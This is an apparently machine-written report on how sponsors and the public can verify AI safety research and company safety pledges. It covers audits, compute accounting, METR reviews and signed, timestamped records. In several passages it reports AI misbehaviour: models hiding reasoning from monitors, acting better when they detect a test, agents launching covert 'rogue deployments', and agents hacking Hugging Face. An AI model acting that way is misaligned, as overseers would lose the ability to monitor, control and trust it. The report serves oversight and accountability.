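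To find runs that the team left out of its log, the inspector has to start from the cloud bill and check whether each job appears in the log. If the provider billed for 260 jobs and the log lists 200, the team has to explain the other 60. Many will be crashes and tests, but a few may be runs in which the probe did badly.

The inspector should also talk to each researcher alone. Someone who did the work can usually say why the team dropped a layer or relabelled a batch of statements. If an AI agent did most of the work, its session records, if the team kept them, should show the reasons.

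How many runs to check depends on how much falsification the sponsor wants to be able to catch. Let *f* be the fraction of records that are false and *k* the number that the inspector checks. Each randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* are genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, and the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 20 of 200 runs are false and the inspector checks 22 at random, the chance of finding at least one false run is about 91%. At half an hour per run, the checks take 11 hours.

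The method is much worse at catching fraud when only a few runs are false. If 2 of the 200 runs are false, a sample of 22 has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them, and the inspector would have to check 137 runs to have a 90% chance. Those two could be the runs behind the paper's main result, so the inspector should do as accountants do and check every run that supports a headline figure, then sample the rest. Even if all 22 sampled runs are genuine, up to about 13% of all runs could still be false, at the usual 95% confidence level.

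These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every false record they check. If the inspector spots only half of them, the chance of catching the 10% falsification drops from 90% to about 68%, and it takes 45 checks to get back to 90%. The figures also depend on the inspector picking the runs after the team has handed over the complete list, because a team that picks the 22 runs itself can leave out the false ones and reduce the chance to zero.

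### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both EU and US rules, the grantee hires the auditor and can normally charge the cost to the public sponsor. Because the grantee can hire someone else next time, the auditor has an interest in keeping it as a client. Professional rules don't remove that interest, but they do limit the obvious conflicts. For example, US rules stop a firm from carrying out the Single Audit if it also prepared the grantee's claim for overheads and those overheads exceeded $1 million in the previous year.

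The best evidence on how much auditors' incentives matter comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect.

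A sponsor of AI safety research could easily copy this arrangement by choosing the accountant itself, paying a flat fee and having somebody recheck a few items. Finding an independent inspector for the research would be harder, because the field is small and a person who can judge a log of probe runs may well have worked with the team, compete with it or depend on the same funder. The cancer groups accept a similar problem, since their visitors come from hospitals that will be visited in turn. For the probe grant, the sponsor could use a machine learning engineer from outside AI safety, who can check a log without having a stake in the field.

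### What a clean result supports

If the accountant's opinion on the probe grant is clean, the sponsor has strong evidence of spending. It also has weak evidence that work was done, since salaries were paid and code ran on rented computers, and weak evidence of who did the work and when, since the contracts name the researchers and the months. The audit provides no evidence about where the paper's figures came from, whether the methods were sound or whether the result matters for safety.

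An inspector who repeats a good sample of the runs and checks the log against the cloud bill can add fairly strong evidence about whether work took place and where the results came from. Establishing who did the work still depends partly on what people say in the calls.

A financial audit and a site inspection could both find nothing wrong with the team whose false statements mostly contain the word "not". Every payslip would match a bank transfer, and every rerun would reproduce the score in the log, including the 97%, even though the probe detects negation. An inspector reading the dataset might notice this, but only by asking whether the experiment was any good, which neither the accountant nor the inspector was hired to do.

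## Checking AI companies' promises of safety work

When an AI company pledges to do safety research, it funds the work, does it and reports on it. The public is the sponsor only in the sense that the company made the promise to it. The public has no grant agreement, no final payment to withhold and no right to send in an accountant, so it usually has to rely on what the company publishes and what employees tell journalists. The best-known case is a pledge OpenAI made in 2023.

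### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the pledge of compute (computing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models) in two ways. At the top, it says the company is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it says the 20% will be spread over four years and go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", with contributions from many teams, which sounds more like a promise to work on a problem.

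Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to 20% (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but the sources said executives routinely turned the team down. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, so the public learned of the shortfall only because some employees took a risk.

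One source said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. If the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, safety research would get 80 units over the four years under the first reading and 20 under either of the others. Under the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year would be on schedule.

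The pledge also covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute started at 100 units and doubled every year, it would add up to 1,500 units over the four years. The 80 units would be 5.3% of that, and the 20 units 1.3%.

In a 2024 letter, U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. The company said it would, over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". That is broader than the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI described a new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Under Altman's description, the existing work could count towards the 20%.

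In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the pledge in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarises the investigation, and the blogger Zvi quotes the passage about the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put the team's share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said most of that compute was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

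The two investigations may share sources, but together they are strong evidence that the team never got 20% a year. They are weaker evidence against the 5% reading, because the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what it had in July 2023. If the total had tripled since then, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the original amount. OpenAI could in principle still meet the pledge under the reading that puts most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, although the team that most people took the pledge to be about no longer exists.

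### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

OpenAI could have prevented most of this dispute by adding a paragraph to its announcement. The pledge needed to specify the total from which safety research would get 20%, and a period short enough for someone to notice a shortfall. Quarterly periods would have suited OpenAI, which already budgeted that way.

It should also have counted the compute used, because a team can receive an allocation and lack the staff to use it, or lose it to a product launch halfway through the quarter. The quality of the chips matters too. If safety researchers get 20% of a company's chips, but each of those chips does a third as much work per hour as the others, the researchers have only about 8% of the company's computing power.

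The method for checking such figures is compute accounting, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described. A large cluster normally has scheduling software that records who submitted each job, how many chips it ran on and for how long. If the company labels each job with a project, an accountant can calculate the computing used by each job by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the chip's speed, then divide the total for safety research by the total for all jobs.

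An outsider with access to the company's computing log can recalculate the share used for safety and then check whether the log is accurate. They can pick some safety jobs at random and ask the people who ran them what the jobs were for. They can also compare the log's total with electricity and cloud bills to look for missing computing. If the company leaves half its non-safety computing out of the log, a true safety share of 10% looks like 18%.

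The easiest pledge to check is a fixed quantity, such as 50 million hours a year on a named type of chip. The auditor only has to confirm that the safety jobs ran and were safety research, and doesn't need to know what else the company was running. But a fixed quantity becomes less impressive as the company grows. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically hard to do well, but they mainly want it for a harder task, showing that a company has no undisclosed large training run.

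### What counts as safety work

A company with an accurate log can still meet its target by counting more kinds of work as safety. In a survey included in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents with a frontier-class reasoning model running at maximum effort. This precaution is sensible and presumably uses a lot of compute, but it is not research into controlling systems smarter than people. If it counted towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the pledge partly by using its own product more.

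Test scores don't settle what counts as safety work either. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report progress, measure anything different from general ability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

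Many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%. Ordinary capability tests averaged 67.5%, so MT-Bench measured general ability as well as many tests designed for that purpose. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present the resulting rise in its MT-Bench score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

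The models in the study are old, and newer benchmarks may behave differently. The study's scope is also narrower than its name suggests. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A high correlation is a reason to distrust a benchmark as evidence of safety progress, but the research behind the score may still have been worthwhile, since some work makes models both safer and more useful.

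The better rule is probably to define safety work by project. The company would publish a list of qualifying projects at the start of each period, with a sentence on the risk each one addresses. A few outside researchers would rule on doubtful cases, and might ask whether the company would have done the project anyway to sell its product. People would disagree about some of the answers, as they would about the relevance of the probe grant, but the company couldn't change the list afterwards.

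Headcount is a cruder measure than compute but much easier to report. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on teams focused on safety research. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

### Four levels of audit

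Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check the leading AI companies' safety and security claims, with secure access to nonpublic information. The audits would cover far more than research pledges, including the companies' models, their security against theft, and how they make release decisions. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), similar to accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. At each higher level, the auditor takes less of what the company says on trust.

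| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor still assumes | Evidence about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Mostly the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical | Allocation records and staff interviews |
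| AAL-3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Detailed logs whose origin the auditor can check cryptographically |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or invented a wholly new way to cheat | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and surprise inspections |

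Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose estimates, but even the cheapest audit would cost at least as much as the whole probe grant. That is a reasonable price for a company that spends billions, but far too much for a team of three.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. The auditor would need tools that detect undisclosed training and records that prove how a company trained a model. Sealed hardware that lets an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets had worked only on small systems not in commercial use. The company would also have to let outsiders examine anything they liked for years, and AAL-4 would need several independent teams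 and probably a government. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

Checking a pledge like OpenAI's probably doesn't require the top two levels. An AAL-2 auditor would have asked for the allocation records and interviewed the Superalignment team, whose members were unhappy about their compute. The top two levels are meant for companies that forge their logs and coach their staff, which nobody has accused OpenAI of doing here. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations, including METR, that already assess AI companies, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits, but this doesn't affect the argument about what each kind of access can reveal.

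### What outside reviewers have found

METR has published several reviews of safety reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They are among the best examples of what an outsider can do with a company's cooperation. In the first report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report without redactions, a draft of an internal review by an Anthropic team, and samples of the test data, and it interviewed key employees. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

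METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about one important point, because the model might be able to reason about harmful goals without writing it down where a monitor could see it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic improved its report in response.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 after asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. One concern was that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested.

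METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion for other reasons.

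In both 2026 reviews, METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for some time without a disaster. A reviewer who must report before release doesn't have that evidence.

These reviews are good evidence about soundness. They are weaker evidence that the underlying work took place as described, because METR got much of its information from documents Anthropic chose to share and answers from Anthropic's staff. METR did not rerun every test or inspect the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues class the best outside assessments of early 2026 as AAL-1.

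METR has since gone beyond reading companies' reports. For a study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The companies probably would not have published this about themselves unprompted.

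The company still decides how much the reviewer sees. In summer 2026, METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data from only one week of the operation. If that is right, the investigators had the same problem as an inspector who checks only the runs the grantee picks.

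Donations fund METR, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for fees as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories. But it depends on the companies for access, and they also let it use their models for free. A reviewer who is too harsh might not be invited back, although METR's May review suggests it is willing to take that risk.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything a reviewer would want to see. A detailed compute log could help a competitor work out what a company was training and how. A description of the company's security could help a thief steal its models, and some test results could help people misuse them. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls restrict what a company may share, and that companies may worry that an auditor who also works for a rival could leak their secrets.

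Most of these arguments are against publication, which an audit doesn't require. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI company could have auditors work at its offices on company devices, let only a few of them see the most sensitive files, and sue anyone who leaked information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

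An outsider can also review what a company keeps secret. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages removed from Anthropic's 2025 report. METR found that they covered topics such as how the company trained its models and filtered its data, and that the company had marked each gap. METR judged the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing evidence on how much its models had improved. Anthropic added some detail to the public report.

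Confidential review requires the public to trust the reviewer. METR published the questions on its assurance checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the answers were good. For a compute pledge, though, the company could publish a single percentage each quarter and show the log only to the auditor. Competitors would probably learn little from the percentage.

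### Scorecards from public information

Researchers without special access can still compare what companies promised with what they have published. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 companies that had signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, searched for each company's own public evidence up to the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever they found enough. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

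A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that the company did nothing. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17%, but some companies may have had strong protections that they didn't disclose.

The method can also give companies too much credit. One of the 30 questions was whether the company advances AI safety research, and a company could earn the point by publishing some. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so Fortune's account of the Superalignment team couldn't count against OpenAI, even though it was published well within the study period. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion and that companies report on what they did, for example after six months.

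The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. To assess nine companies on 37 indicators for its summer 2026 index, it collected public documents, press investigations and survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

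This index uses press reports, which makes it harder for companies to earn good grades through their own announcements, but the grades depend more on judgement. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and some indicators reflect a view about policy. One is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful.

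Scorecards are better at showing when a promise changes. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. An auditor who checked a company only against its current policy could miss these changes.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must generally explain why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require an independent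 audit, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more outside checking. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to have independent evaluators assess each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public may see only a summary of these documents.

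Neither the Californian law nor the code requires a company to do a set amount of safety research or gives the public a right to inspect its compute logs. If a company made OpenAI's 2023 pledge in California today and later falsely claimed to have kept it, the ban on misleading statements might apply, but the state's attorney general would first have to establish what the 20% meant.

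## Signed and timestamped records of work

An inspector who compares the probe team's paper with its logs has to assume the logs are the originals. The team had a year to edit them, and an ordinary text file doesn't reliably record who changed it or when. Hashes, digital signatures and trusted timestamps can solve much of this problem for almost no money.

### How the three tools work

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, a number of fixed length that a program calculates from a file of any length. The widely used method SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a sponsor receives the hash of a dataset in March and the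 dataset itself in December, it can hash the dataset and compare the two hashes, which will match if the team hasn't changed a character since March and differ if it has.

The team can send a hash without revealing unpublished work, because nobody can reconstruct the file from it unless they can guess the contents. If the file contained only a predicted accuracy as a whole percentage, a rival could hash all 101 possibilities from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

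To make digital signatures, a researcher's software generates two linked numbers, a secret key that the researcher keeps and a public key that anyone may have. It then calculates each signature from the secret key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching one without the secret key. The check doesn't show who owns the key, so the sponsor should list the researchers' public keys in the grant agreement.

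A signer can set the computer's clock to anything, so a trusted timestamp has to come from somebody else. Usually the team sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. *GOVERNR* (Datta, Chua and Gu, 2023) describes ways to avoid relying on one authority. A researcher can print the hash in a newspaper, or have several research institutions sign it jointly so that no single one can forge the date. The researcher can also add it to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and nobody can easily rewrite. Blockchains can be slow, but a sponsor only needs to know the day.

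### A record for the probe grant

Before it has any results, the team writes down which models and layers it will test, how it will score the probes and what score would count as success. It hashes this plan, gets a timestamp and sends both to the sponsor. When the paper arrives, the sponsor can see whether the team lowered the score required for success after looking at the results.

The team hashes the dataset as soon as it is ready. If someone later notices that too many of the false statements contain the word "not", the team hashes the repaired dataset and keeps the old hash in the record. Each run's log includes the hashes of the dataset and the code, so a reader can tell which version the run was supposed to have used.

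Each log should also include the hash of the log before it. If the team deleted or edited log 56, the hash in log 57 would no longer match. To hide the change, the team would have to rewrite log 57 and everything after it, and the new logs wouldn't match the hashes that already had timestamps. The team therefore needs to timestamp only the latest log, say every Friday, to show that all the earlier ones existed by then too. It could still rewrite any logs written since the last timestamp, which may be up to a week old. A team that asked for its first timestamp in December could have written all 200 logs the night before.

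The team sends the paper with a list of the logs behind each figure. The lead researcher signs the list, and the host institution signs a statement that it employed the researchers from January to December.

Signatures and timestamps are useless if the team loses the files, so the sponsor or the university should keep a copy. Some files are confidential, as they might be in a study of dangerous capabilities. For these, Datta and colleagues built a tool that encrypts files in the researcher's browser before an institution stores them, and sends only hashes for timestamping. The researcher can also split a key between the institution and an ombudsman, so that they can open the files only together. They can do this for an auditor years later, even if the researcher has left.

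### What a perfect record can hide

Hashing a file does not show that its contents are true. If the lead researcher types 97% into a log that should read 61% and then hashes it, every later check of the hash will succeed. Timestamped records do make this fraud harder, because the researcher has to falsify each log as it is produced, before seeing the rest of the results. If the researcher waits and changes only the paper's main table, it won't match the logs. Showing that a log came from a real run takes other methods.

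A signature doesn't show who did the work. A researcher can sign records of runs that a student or an AI agent carried out, and an agent with access to the researcher's secret key can sign them itself.

The runs could also be old, because a timestamp only shows that a file existed by a certain date. If a student in another laboratory did all 200 runs two years ago, the team could add the logs to the chain at about four a week and collect a genuine timestamp every Friday. Datta and colleagues mention the partial remedy of including something nobody could have known earlier, such as winning lottery numbers. The sponsor could send the team a random number on the first day and require the team to use it to choose which statements to hold back for testing. Scores from old runs would then come from the wrong statements. But the team could refit its probes on the old activations in minutes, so the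 random number is better evidence of when the scores were produced than of when the work behind them was done.

Omission is probably the hardest problem. The chain stops the team from removing a logged run, but the team can try every setting in private and log only the runs that went well. It could also timestamp ten plans that predict ten different results, then later produce the one whose prediction came true. The sponsor can prevent this by accepting only the plan it received on the first day. The sponsor still has to compare the log with the cloud bill to find missing runs.

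### A real approval of the wrong draft

The items in a record can all be genuine and still refer to different versions of a claim. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that is edited after approval in a way that changes its meaning. The evidence, analysis and approval still refer to the first version, but readers see the second, which omits one of the limitations, so the claim looks better supported than it is.

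Suppose a professor at the host university approves a draft in which the probes detect false statements about geography. A week later the team shortens the abstract and cuts "about geography", which makes the claim broader. If the professor signed a letter approving "the paper" without identifying the version, the signature is still valid and the letter seems to cover the new abstract. If the letter includes the hash of the draft, anyone can hash the published paper and see that it is a different file. But correcting a comma also changes the hash, so the professor has to approve the final file too, or somebody has to decide whether the change matters.

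Tiltack and colleagues propose a permit to publish one exact version, once. A verifier checks six things, including the evidence, the analysis, the human approval and what readers will see. Each check ends in a pass, a specific failure or a finding that nobody can verify the point. A permit requires all six passes, so strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval. In the team's own tests on formal models, all 76 unsafe configurations produced the expected warning, but nobody has yet shown that the design works in practice.

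A record that matches each approval to an exact version can still contain bad approvals. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study of an automated checker in production use that accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported (96%). A perfect record would have tied each of those approvals to the right text without preventing any of them.

### Existing standards

Sponsors can use an existing standard for these records. Verifiable Credentials, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out how one party can sign a claim so that others can check it. The university's statement about its employees would fit this format.

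Two others, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), come from software security, where a company wants to know that the program it installs came from the source code it reviewed. With in-toto, a project's owner lists the expected steps and who may perform them, and whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. SLSA grades how far a user can trust such records. Its higher levels require the service that builds the program, rather than the developer, to produce them. Turning a dataset into a table of results is similar enough to building a program that a research team could use both.

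SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) adds a shared log. The log's operator checks each signed statement against a registration policy, adds it to a list from which nobody can remove it unnoticed, and returns a receipt. If several sponsors used the same log, a team would find it harder to show each of them a different history. Tiltack and colleagues point out that SCITT deliberately leaves the meaning of the statements to its users. The log could therefore hold the professor's approval without anyone checking which draft it was for.

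### Hypercerts

A hypercert describes a whole piece of work in a standard form, so that different funders and evaluators can refer to the same thing. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), which develops the format, originally gave it six fields. It has since changed them, as its *Core Data Model* and *Activity Claim* pages show. A hypercert for the probe grant might look like this:

| Field | 2023 version | Current version | Entry for the probe grant |
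|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Yes | Yes | The named researchers |
| What they did | Yes | Yes | Tested probes for false statements in three open-weight models |
| When they did it | Yes | Yes | January to December |
| Where they did it | No | Yes | Left blank |
| Kind of impact | Yes | No | AI safety |
| Period of impact | Yes | No | From January, with no end date |
| Owners' rights | Yes | Yes | Public display of support |

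Even the 2023 version had no field for the size of the impact. In the foundation's example, a hypercert covers the protection of 200 trees. The project might claim that this removed five tons of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and an auditor who found some unhealthy trees might estimate four tons. Both figures would be evaluations, which anyone could compare. In the current version, people describe impact in separate measurements and evaluations that link to the main record.

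The first hypercerts were tokens on a blockchain. Owners could divide them, for example by giving a funder 10% and keeping 90% to sell later. The foundation wanted no two hypercerts to cover the same work, so that a team couldn't sell the same impact twice. But users could create a hypercert with any content, on more than one blockchain, so the foundation planned software to help people spot overlaps.

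The foundation has since moved the records to the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. Its page *Why AT Protocol?* explains that publishing a token required a cryptocurrency wallet, a transaction and a fee, which made hypercerts harder to use for the researchers and organisations the foundation wanted to reach. People can now create a record with an ordinary account, sign it with the account's key and store it on a server of their choice. The foundation still plans to use blockchains for funding but has not built that part.

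The user's own software sets the creation date in the new records, so the date is not a trusted timestamp. A sponsor could easily miss this weakness. The probe team would still have to get a trusted timestamp from someone else.

Anyone may evaluate a hypercert without the team's permission. The foundation's *Working with Evaluations* suggests experts, community members and automated scripts as evaluators. Evaluators sign their assessments and keep them in their own accounts, so a team can't delete a bad one. Each evaluation includes a hash of the record it assesses, which is a good defence against the version problem. But the probe team could publish a hypercert for 200 runs that never happened and write a glowing evaluation of them too.

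Protocol Labs, a research funder and technology company that helped develop hypercerts, runs a grants platform that saves each application as a hypercert on the applicant's server, according to the Hypercerts Foundation. This creates a fixed record of what the applicant promised, which the funder could later compare with the final report, but it is not evidence that the research was finished.

### Paying after the work is done

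The foundation sees hypercerts as especially useful for retroactive funding, where the sponsor pays only for finished work. Protocol Labs gives the example of ProjectTogether, a Berlin non-profit that shifted resources to help Ukrainian refugees in 2022 and got funding for that work afterwards.

This saves the sponsor from guessing which proposals will succeed, but the team still needs salaries in the meantime. One way to cover them is an impact certificate, which gives an investor a share of any later payment in return for paying the team at the start. Suppose an investor pays $300,000 for the probe team's entire certificate and thinks the project has a 40% chance of success. Because the sponsor pays nothing for failures, it has to offer at least $750,000 for a success, or the investor will expect to lose money.

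Protocol Labs argues that retroactive funding also encourages honest evaluation. After an ordinary grant, neither the funder nor the grantee wants to hear that the project failed, whereas a funder that hasn't paid yet wants to know. That seems right about the funder, but all the money the team and its investors receive now depends on the verdict, so they have more reason to falsify results than a grantee who has already been paid.

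The Hypercerts Foundation advises against retroactive funding for projects that could do serious harm, because the sponsor can refuse to pay but can't impose a penalty. An investor could profit from backing a project that is equally likely to do great good or great damage, since the investor loses nothing extra if it does damage. This matters for AI safety, where research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

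### What the trials found

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten ran a trial with the prediction market company Manifold. They promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and investors backed 18. Six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and Alexander and Manifold used the median. Investors had spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at $21,125, as Alexander (2023) reports in *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. Only one project made a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125 and making three projects profitable.

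The profitable project was a series of workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300. The organiser expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the result at $7,500. A signed attendance list could have proved that 60 students came, but not what their attendance was worth. Alexander thought one could put that value at $100,000 by making some hopeful assumptions about the students' careers.

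The judges disagreed most about a project to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India, using blockchain certificates. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. The project wasn't finished, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. Alexander offered its backers a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded.

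Manifund, which Manifold's founders set up to run impact markets, then tried certificates in three more programmes. *Manifund Q1 Retro* (2024) reports that it still hadn't found a case where they led to better funding decisions. In one programme, evaluators valued the projects every month, which took a long time. Participation fell each month, and the final verdicts came a month late. The best projects had received no money from investors at the start, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. In a later post, *What happened to impact markets?*, one of Manifund's founders concedes that small trials "didn't pan out" because the complications weren't worth it, but still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate large-scale philanthropy.

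AI Safety Impact Markets gave up tradable certificates, partly because it expected too few people to trade each one. It renamed itself GiveWiki and began ranking donors by how well their past choices had turned out, so that others could follow the best donors. *Regrant up to $600,000 with GiveWiki* reports that about 50 donors with $614,401 to give had expressed interest, but that a user's recommendations would probably move less than 10% of that.

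GiveWiki planned to have evaluators assess whether work was done separately from how much it was worth, two questions that certificates tend not to distinguish. *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* gives the example of a project that promised a book. Evaluators would first check whether the book existed and looked like the product of real effort. They would then estimate how much they would pay to bring it into existence, or to undo it if it was harmful. A timestamped file helps show that the work was done but is of little use in estimating its value.

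### Paying for evaluation

The hypercerts blog post *Funding for Impact, Not Intention* proposes that a sponsor spend 5–10% of a funding pool on evaluation. Its example is a $2 million pool for AI safety papers and open-source software that teams have already finished. The teams would create hypercerts, a small group of evaluators would assess them, and the sponsor would buy shares in the ones it wanted to reward.

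That gives the evaluators $100,000 to $200,000. If 40 teams enter, they have $2,500 to $5,000 per team, which might pay an expert to read the paper closely and rerun some of the code. If 400 enter, they have $250 to $500 per team and can do little more than skim. A sponsor would have to limit entries or run a quick first round.

The same share of the probe grant would be $15,000 to $30,000. Checking 22 runs takes 11 hours, which would cost $1,650 at $150 an hour. The hashes and timestamps would cost very little. The sponsor could spend most of the rest on somebody qualified to judge the dataset, the methods and the conclusions.

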